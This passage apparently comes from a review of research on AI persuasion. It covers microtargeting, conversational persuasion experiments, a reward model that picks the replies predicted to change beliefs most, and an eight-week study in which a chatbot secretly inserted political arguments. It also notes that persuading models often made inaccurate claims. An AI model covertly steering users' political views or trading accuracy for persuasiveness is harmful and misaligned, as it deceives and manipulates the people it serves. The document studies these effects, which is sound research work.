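An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose keen shoppers buy a product 2% of the time and everyone else buys it 0.2% of the time, whichever advertisement they see. If the platform shows the matched advertisement to an audience with 30% keen shoppers, 0.74% of that audience will buy. If it shows the mismatched one to an audience with 10% keen shoppers, 0.38% will buy. The matched advertisement would seem almost twice as effective, although neither had any effect.

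Later experiments assigned personality-matched political advertisements directly. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found a small advantage for matched advertisements in four studies and showed that AI could automate the matching. They calculated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of a five-point scale on which they rated how persuasive an advertisement was. But someone may rate an advertisement highly because she likes its style or already agreed with it, without changing her opinion.

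Matched messages seem to keep their persuasive advantage even when people know about the technique. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political advertisements, and the warnings did not eliminate the advantage of matching (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### Messages written for one reader

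A language model can write a new message for each person, while a campaign with a fixed set of advertisements can only choose the closest match. The first large political tests of this used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages with and without access to political and demographic information about the reader. Both kinds were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more so on average. Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), noting that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that future models might do better.

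*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and colleagues, is often cited on the other side. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 out-persuaded a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of debates when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. This figure combines the value of the information with any other advantage GPT-4 had over humans. Isolating the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it.

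*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) compared a single generic message with a tailored message and two kinds of conversation. Most of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations were demonstrably more persuasive than the generic message.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper, describes the findings on personalization as conflicting. Much of the conflict arises because researchers measured different things. Studies in which people rate messages tend to favour tailoring, while the tests by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues, which measured people's positions on issues, found no clear advantage. In the trial of physical activity messages by Song and colleagues, participants likewise preferred the personalized messages, but their motivation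 changed little.

The baseline also matters in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), which compared tailored messages with both generic and deliberately mismatched ones. In each of two experiments, about 650 people read six short appeals from cancer charities and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Behavioral scientists or ordinary people wrote half of the appeals, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Each tailored appeal addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In a mismatch, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

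Compared with generic appeals, mismatched appeals reduced donations in the first experiment, and tailored appeals increased them in the second. A study that compared only matched and mismatched appeals would have counted the first effect as a benefit of tailoring. But a charity that knows nothing about its readers would send a generic appeal, so it would not lose those donations. The outcome was real money, which is better evidence than a rating, although giving away a few cents is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

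AI may also be better at writing for a general audience than for one type of person. When Meguellati and colleagues asked people to choose between advertisements matched to their personality, they chose the AI's version over the human expert's 51% of the time. For advertisements built on general principles, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, they chose the AI's version 59% of the time. The two studies used different kinds of advertisement, so the contrast is only suggestive.

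### The largest test of personalization

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Everyone then rated the position again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

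The researchers randomized whether the system had information about the person, and tried three ways of using it:

- **In the instructions.** The model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
- **In the training examples.** The researchers trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine further details, such as age, education, ideology and party.
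- **In the choice of replies.** A separate model used the same information to choose the most promising reply from several candidates.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all three methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this effect with those of other changes the researchers studied.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
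|---|---|
| Giving the system information about the person | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
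| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The interval for personalization excludes zero, so information about the person helped. These conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average, and the 0.43-point gain from personalization made them only about 5% more persuasive. Campaign contact near a general election has a much smaller average effect, around half a point. If an AI conversation gained half a vote per hundred people in a real election and personalization helped by the same proportion, personalization would add about one vote per 4,000 people.

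Facts and evidence worked better than the techniques that depend most on understanding the listener. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, even though the claims weren't always true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

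### A model that predicts belief change

The reward model in these experiments is close to the optimizer that many forecasts imagine. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's belief would change. It then guided new conversations:

1. The chatbot drafts 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment.
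2. The reward model predicts the change in belief that would follow each one.
3. The chatbot sends the reply with the highest prediction.
4. The person answers, and the process starts again.

A predicted change in belief includes any change the person would have made without the message, so it is not the same as the message's predicted effect. This would be a serious flaw in a persuasion score, which compares different people, but it matters less for the reward model, which compares possible replies to the same person at the same moment. That change is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest.

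The reward model could still mistake a correlation for a cause. If a chatbot in its training data wrote "I'm glad we agree" mostly to people who had already changed their minds, the phrase would predict a large change in belief without causing one. The researchers guarded against such errors by randomizing whether the reward model chose the replies. Even with any such errors, it increased the persuasiveness of open models by an average of 2.3 points. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike.

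Giving the reward model a person's age, politics and initial opinion helped little, but such information may still be useful. By Gelman's reasoning about interactions, 56,283 conversations might be enough to learn which replies work for everyone but too few to learn which work better for some people than for others. Also, all the drafts in a conversation followed the strategy the researchers had assigned to it, so the reward model could choose a better story for Ana but couldn't choose a story for Ana and statistics for Ben. A system that could choose both the strategy and the draft might benefit more from personal data.

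### Which strategies work in newer models

An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people, using arguments about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, AI conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign-style video.

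The researchers reused an instruction that had worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told the model to rely on information. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 points to 20 but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Averaged over all the models, it made no clear difference. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore has to test instructions on the model they plan to use, much as a campaign has to test advertisements in the current election.

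Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, including asking about the person's situation and responding directly to their claims. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association with attitude change. Each extra point on its five-point rating went with a shift of 0.38 points on the five-point attitude scale. Arguing against the person's position went with a shift of about a third of a point in the opposite direction.

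These results are associations, because the researchers did not randomize the strategies. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has started to agree, and more likely to keep arguing with someone who hasn't, so the same pattern could appear even if neither strategy had any effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding out which strategies work would require assigning them at random.

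### Learning from what the person says

Every chatbot in these experiments, including those in the "non-personalized" groups, adapted to the person it was talking to. If Ana says she opposes a higher minimum wage because her brother runs a café, the chatbot can talk about small businesses in its next reply. It can do this without a profile of her or an estimate of how persuadable she is.

Sometimes the comparison group starts with even more information. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked companies as investments, and researchers adapted an AI's style to their personalities and its arguments to their demographics and values. In all four groups, including the one with neither kind of personalization, the AI received each person's initial ranking and their reasons for it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that other studies count the use of someone's initial preferences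 as personalization. The same chatbot could therefore be the personalized version in one experiment and the comparison in another.

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) propose a way to define what such experiments measure. They define a chatbot's policy as the rule that takes everything said so far and returns the next message, or a range of possible messages from which the chatbot draws one. When researchers randomly assign people to chatbots with different instructions, they can estimate the average effect of using one policy instead of another, even though no two people have the same conversation. This requires each policy to stay fixed during the experiment, so a chatbot that changed how it replied based on conversations with earlier participants would violate the condition.

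Randomizing the policy does not reveal the effect of a particular message in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot uses an argument about small businesses mainly with people who have mentioned a family business. Those people may be easier or harder to persuade than others, so comparing them with people who never heard the argument would be misleading. A fair comparison needs people whose conversations were the same up to that point, but after a few replies almost every conversation is unique. Researchers could instead randomize the message at a chosen moment, but its effect would still depend on what came before. Fresh and Shin note that the same sentence can sound sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one.

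In these terms, the experiments on personalization compare two policies that both respond to what the person says. Only one of them also has information from before the conversation:

value of prior data = average outcome when the chatbot has a profile and reads the replies − average outcome when it only reads the replies

value of adaptation = average outcome when the chatbot reads the replies − average outcome when it follows a fixed script

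The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found is an estimate of the value of prior data about a person, and we can infer little from it about the value of adapting during the conversation. A chatbot could gain a lot from adapting to each person and almost nothing from a profile, because it can learn the useful parts by asking. In the simplest of the three methods, the profile was just the person's opinion and the reasons for it, which most people would reveal in their first reply.

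The advantage of conversations over written messages also reflects more than adaptation. GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, but a conversation also contains more facts, takes more time and requires the person to respond. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots typically wrote between 600 and 760 words. A better comparison would be with a scripted chatbot that sends equally long arguments over the same number of turns but ignores the answers. However, people might find such a chatbot annoying, which would make adaptation look more valuable than it is.

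One small experiment did randomize whether a chatbot adapted to the person during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot used these measurements to choose its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all the conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements, compared with 12 of 46 without them.

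The chatbot may not have learned anything about the individual, although this looks like the heart-rate optimizer that Shapira imagined. When the chatbot received the measurements, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. It then asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might make it more persuasive to anyone. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether the measurements mattered.

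## AI persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

A conversation with an AI can change people's opinions considerably, and giving the AI information about the person it is talking to adds little to this effect. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot about politics. Researchers know much less about what happens when people use chatbots for their own purposes.

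### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

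The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
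| Elite debaters after coaching | about 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | an instruction to supply information | 13 to 14 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching made no statistically significant difference, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

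The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The money was real but the stakes were low, and typing may not have suited canvassers who usually raise money in person.

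For this experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. They drew on *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults in which AI conversations had sizable effects on actions such as signing a real petition. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that study showed that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act. An optimizer that learned only from changes in opinion might therefore choose the wrong approach for changing behaviour.

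Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

### More information, faster

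The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI produced about 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300.

To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of its empathy and of how enjoyable it was also fell, but only by about half as much.

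The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

This is good evidence that speed and volume together gave the AI its lead, but the researchers limited both at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12.

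The AI needed no information about the person it was talking to. It had the same instruction for everyone, and its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, which were defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics. An AI can therefore beat the best human persuaders in text conversations without an estimate of how persuadable each person is.

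### Voters in three elections

Opinions on policy are easier to change than votes. Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbot to argue for one candidate while being respectful and sticking to facts (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*).

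In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and then talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots arguing for the other candidate moved Harris voters by almost 4 points and Trump voters by about 2.3. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) instead attributes a shift of 3.9 points to likely Trump voters. Chatbots that supported a person's preferred candidate had little effect. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect".

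The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one participant in ten in those countries reported changing their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about Trump, which would fit Broockman and Kalla's finding that new information affects voters more when they know less about a candidate.

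Chatbots have not always been more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models were more persuasive than a video in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues. But watching a video of that length takes a voter much less time and effort than having a conversation.

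Nature Asia points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign. Outside an experiment, people might resist such a chatbot more or never start a conversation with it.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of giving a hidden political aim to a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. They built a service with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial chatbots, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot.

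Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks, which gave them time to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no hidden instruction.
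- **One open conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no hidden instruction, but at the end of the eight weeks these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. A supporter of the policy who asked about taxes, for example, might read a brief remark about its drawbacks. The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

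The next table compares the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Position on paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
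| Sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up over time.

A shift of 1 point would still be larger than the usual effect of campaign contact late in a general election, where Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect is zero. But the interval around the 1-point estimate includes zero. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close race.

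Even though the persuasion was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably lose more users.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday questions about work and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

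But rarity explains only a little more than half of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who read at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If reading such arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that. Dividing it by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among people who encountered the argument because of their assignment. The rarity of the arguments therefore roughly halved the covert effect, and their weakness cut what remained to about a fifth.

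The covert arguments were weak partly because they were short. In a typical covert conversation, the chatbot wrote about 54 words on basic income, while it wrote about 212 words in the open one. Time may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a participant might have read a covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations in the 24 hours before the survey had offered an opening for the subject, the covert effect was 0.10, three times the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

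An earlier test on the same service helps separate the effect of brevity from that of secrecy. In the first four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, so a hidden instruction can shift opinions when people discuss the topic.

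The effect in this social media test fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 after nine weeks, much closer to that of the covert arguments. The researchers had planned a second survey to measure how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold difference therefore applies immediately after the open conversation and may not hold two months later.

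### More openings, but no larger effect

The researchers also tested whether the covert chatbot had more effect on people who gave it more opportunities to raise basic income. They predicted each person's opportunities by replaying their conversations from before the experiment to a chatbot with the hidden instruction and counting how often it raised the subject. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the covert effect was no larger for people with more predicted opportunities, changing by −0.003 (standard error 0.021) for each additional standard deviation.

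This result shows that not every brief remark works as well as an open conversation, but it is little evidence on whether brief remarks add up. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations, so an effect of 0.034 is about 0.028 per conversation. At that rate, people in the top third would have moved by 0.03 more than those in the bottom third, or roughly 0.014 per standard deviation in predicted openings, which is smaller than the standard error. The experiment would usually have missed a difference of this size, for the same reason that interactions are generally hard to detect.

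The open conversation moved initial supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and initial opponents by 0.22, while the covert arguments seemed to move opponents more. These differences don't show which group is easier to persuade, because supporters heard only arguments against the policy and opponents heard only arguments for it. The chatbot also slipped in favourable remarks more easily than unfavourable ones, so opponents encountered the subject more often.

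### How far the result generalizes

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it has had support from politicians of both parties. The payments and suggested topics also gave the chatbot more openings than ordinary use would. On abortion or immigration, a chatbot would have fewer openings, and users would have firmer opinions. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the service.

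Persuasion may also have been harder in the experiment because the chatbot had instructions to be brief and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot retrieves, or train the model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

The experiment didn't test an optimizer that learns from how much it changes people's opinions. An automated method refined the wording of the hidden instruction, scoring each version on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised basic income, and on whether it did so equally for both sides. A large company could test thousands of covert remarks on millions of users and keep those that worked, though it would need to find out what users believed before and after. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a company could achieve by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions,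 but weaker evidence about what it could achieve after prolonged testing.

### People who choose to listen

Survey experiments assign people to political conversations that they might not choose to have in everyday life. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

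The people who have these conversations may also respond differently from everyone else. The average change in the whole population is:

average change = average chance of a conversation × average effect of a conversation + covariance between the two

Suppose one person in ten would choose to discuss an election with a chatbot, and that such a conversation would move the average person by 10 points. If the people who choose to talk to it respond like everyone else, the average change across the population is 1 point. If they are mostly committed partisans who would move by only 4 points, the average change is 0.4 points. If they are mostly undecided voters who want advice and would move by 20 points, it is 2 points. An experiment that assigns everyone to a conversation measures the 10-point average effect but doesn't show which of these cases is true.

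Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, describes a way to find out, and tests it on one-minute advertisements about gun control:

1. Each person states the lowest payment she would accept to watch an advertisement.
2. The researcher draws a price at random. If it is at least as high as her stated minimum, she takes part and receives the drawn price. Otherwise, she leaves the experiment.
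3. The researcher randomly assigns those who remain to an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or a public service announcement about texting while driving.
4. The researcher compares the effects among people who asked for little money and people who asked for more.

People do best by stating their true minimum, because the stated minimum doesn't affect the price. If Ana would watch for 60 cents but says 90, she loses the chance to watch when the price is 75. If she says 30, she may have to watch for 40.

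The advertisement against gun control lowered support by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was similar however willing people were to watch. The advertisement for gun control had no clear effect on support. It raised the importance of the issue by 0.33 places in a ranking of five issues (interval 0.01 to 0.66) among the third of people most willing to watch, but the estimate was zero among the least willing third.

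This pattern suggests that an average can hide an effect on the people who would really watch, but the evidence is weak. If the estimates for both thirds are about equally noisy, they differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The method also leaves out the people most averse to watching, because a researcher can't make them watch for less than they asked. In this experiment, 60 of 883 people dropped out at that stage. Srinivasan adds that there is little direct evidence that choices in such experiments predict choices in everyday life.

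Researchers could use the same method with chatbots by asking people how much they would need to be paid to discuss an election with one for ten minutes. Velez and colleagues expect that chatbot users who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged people, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. If so, survey experiments overstate the effect of political conversations that people start themselves.

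### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns tried to start these conversations themselves during the 2026 midterm elections. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person usually writes the first text, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI answers questions and records what the voter cares about, which can shape the campaign's later messages. Deseret News (2026) reports that chatbots from one vendor, Convos, are trained on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points.

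Campaigns used AI for more than persuasion. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the chatbots as another way to make people feel heard. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists used AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion. In April, AI agents that would phone voters to persuade them were still only planned.

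A partner at Vector Political, a company that specializes in AI texting, told NPR that 5% to 10% of recipients reply to these texts and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5% to 2% of all recipients have a conversation that long.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 replied. The report doesn't estimate the effect of the texts, and Taylor's easy win doesn't show whether they helped.

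The low reply rate limited how many votes the texts could gain. The open conversation about basic income moved people by 21 points. If all 10,000 text conversations had been as persuasive, and texts without a reply changed nobody's vote, the group would have gained roughly 2,100 votes, or 0.2 points across the whole list. Assuming that every conversation was this persuasive is generous, since some replies may only have asked the group to stop texting.

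A campaign could measure a chatbot's effect on votes by adapting the placebo canvass. It would send everyone the same first text, then randomly choose whether the chatbot talks to each person who replies about the candidate or about something unrelated. The campaign would compare these two groups rather than people who replied with people who didn't, because someone who answers a text about a liberal judge may already favour her. If 10,000 people replied and all of them later said how they had voted, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point, so the campaign could detect an effect of about 3 points.

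Without a comparison of this kind, the chatbots' records show what voters care about but not what would change their votes.

### What ChatGPT tells people who ask

Voters who ignore campaign texts may still ask a chatbot about an election. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded.

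Campaigns can influence chatbots' answers without knowing anything about the people who ask. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on Georgia's Senate race in which chatbots repeatedly cited Jon Ossoff's website because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled.

The answers can also depend on who is asking, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University, tested this in the last four days before the midterms with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information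 about whether memory had been used.

ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so some answers would differ in slant even if memory did nothing. The researchers allowed for this by subtracting:

effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers with the same setting

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized rather than their tone or sources.

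Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, and both came with memory on. One went to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. This person's answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

These preliminary results measure the slant of answers, not their effect on readers. They show that a chatbot can adapt political information to a user's apparent loyalties without estimating what would change that user's mind. Answers that lean towards a voter's own party may also change few votes, since chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American experiment had little effect when they supported the candidate a person already preferred.

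## What the limits imply for forecasts of AI persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhumanly persuasive well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this could have very strange results (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). His prediction could come true without data about individuals, because an AI could be superhumanly persuasive by making the same excellent case to everyone.

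Other forecasts do depend on such data. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* compares some persuasion strategies to complex engine designs, which work only after long refinement. It argues that human persuaders never have enough data or time to refine these strategies on a specific target, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar targets. Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggest that increasingly humanlike systems may form lasting relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result.

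Definitions of superhuman persuasion also vary. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines it as clearly beating the best humans in several respects, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. An AI could do this without hijacking the mind the way an exploit hijacks software. It could also change what people expect others to do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup. Linch now doubts Altman's order of events and thinks superhuman persuasion has become somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

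*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could become superhumanly persuasive by honest means. It would look for actions that benefit both the listener and itself, then show the listener true evidence of the benefit. It would need to know what the listener wants, which it could learn by asking, but it would not need to know how the listener's opinions would respond to different messages.

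### The sceptics

Felix Simon of Oxford, who studies the social effects of AI, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He writes that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but finds no sign of these effects outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

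The election result is weak evidence because a four-point polling error would easily have hidden a 0.2-point Republican gain from the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements also don't converse with anyone, so the election was a test of cheaper production rather than the kind of persuasion that works in experiments. The influence operations are better evidence that attention is scarce, since they found almost no audience, but they show little about how persuasive they would have been with one.

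Sceptics and worriers disagree less about AI's current persuasive ability than the titles of their work suggest. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch guesses that this ability, broadly defined, is between that of a median human and a median professional, largely because AI's effects outside experiments seem small.

### OpenAI's safety rules

OpenAI's earlier safety rules covered persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated the political persuasiveness of its o1 model as a medium risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion, which is also missing from its list of risks that need more research. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to persuasion's removal.

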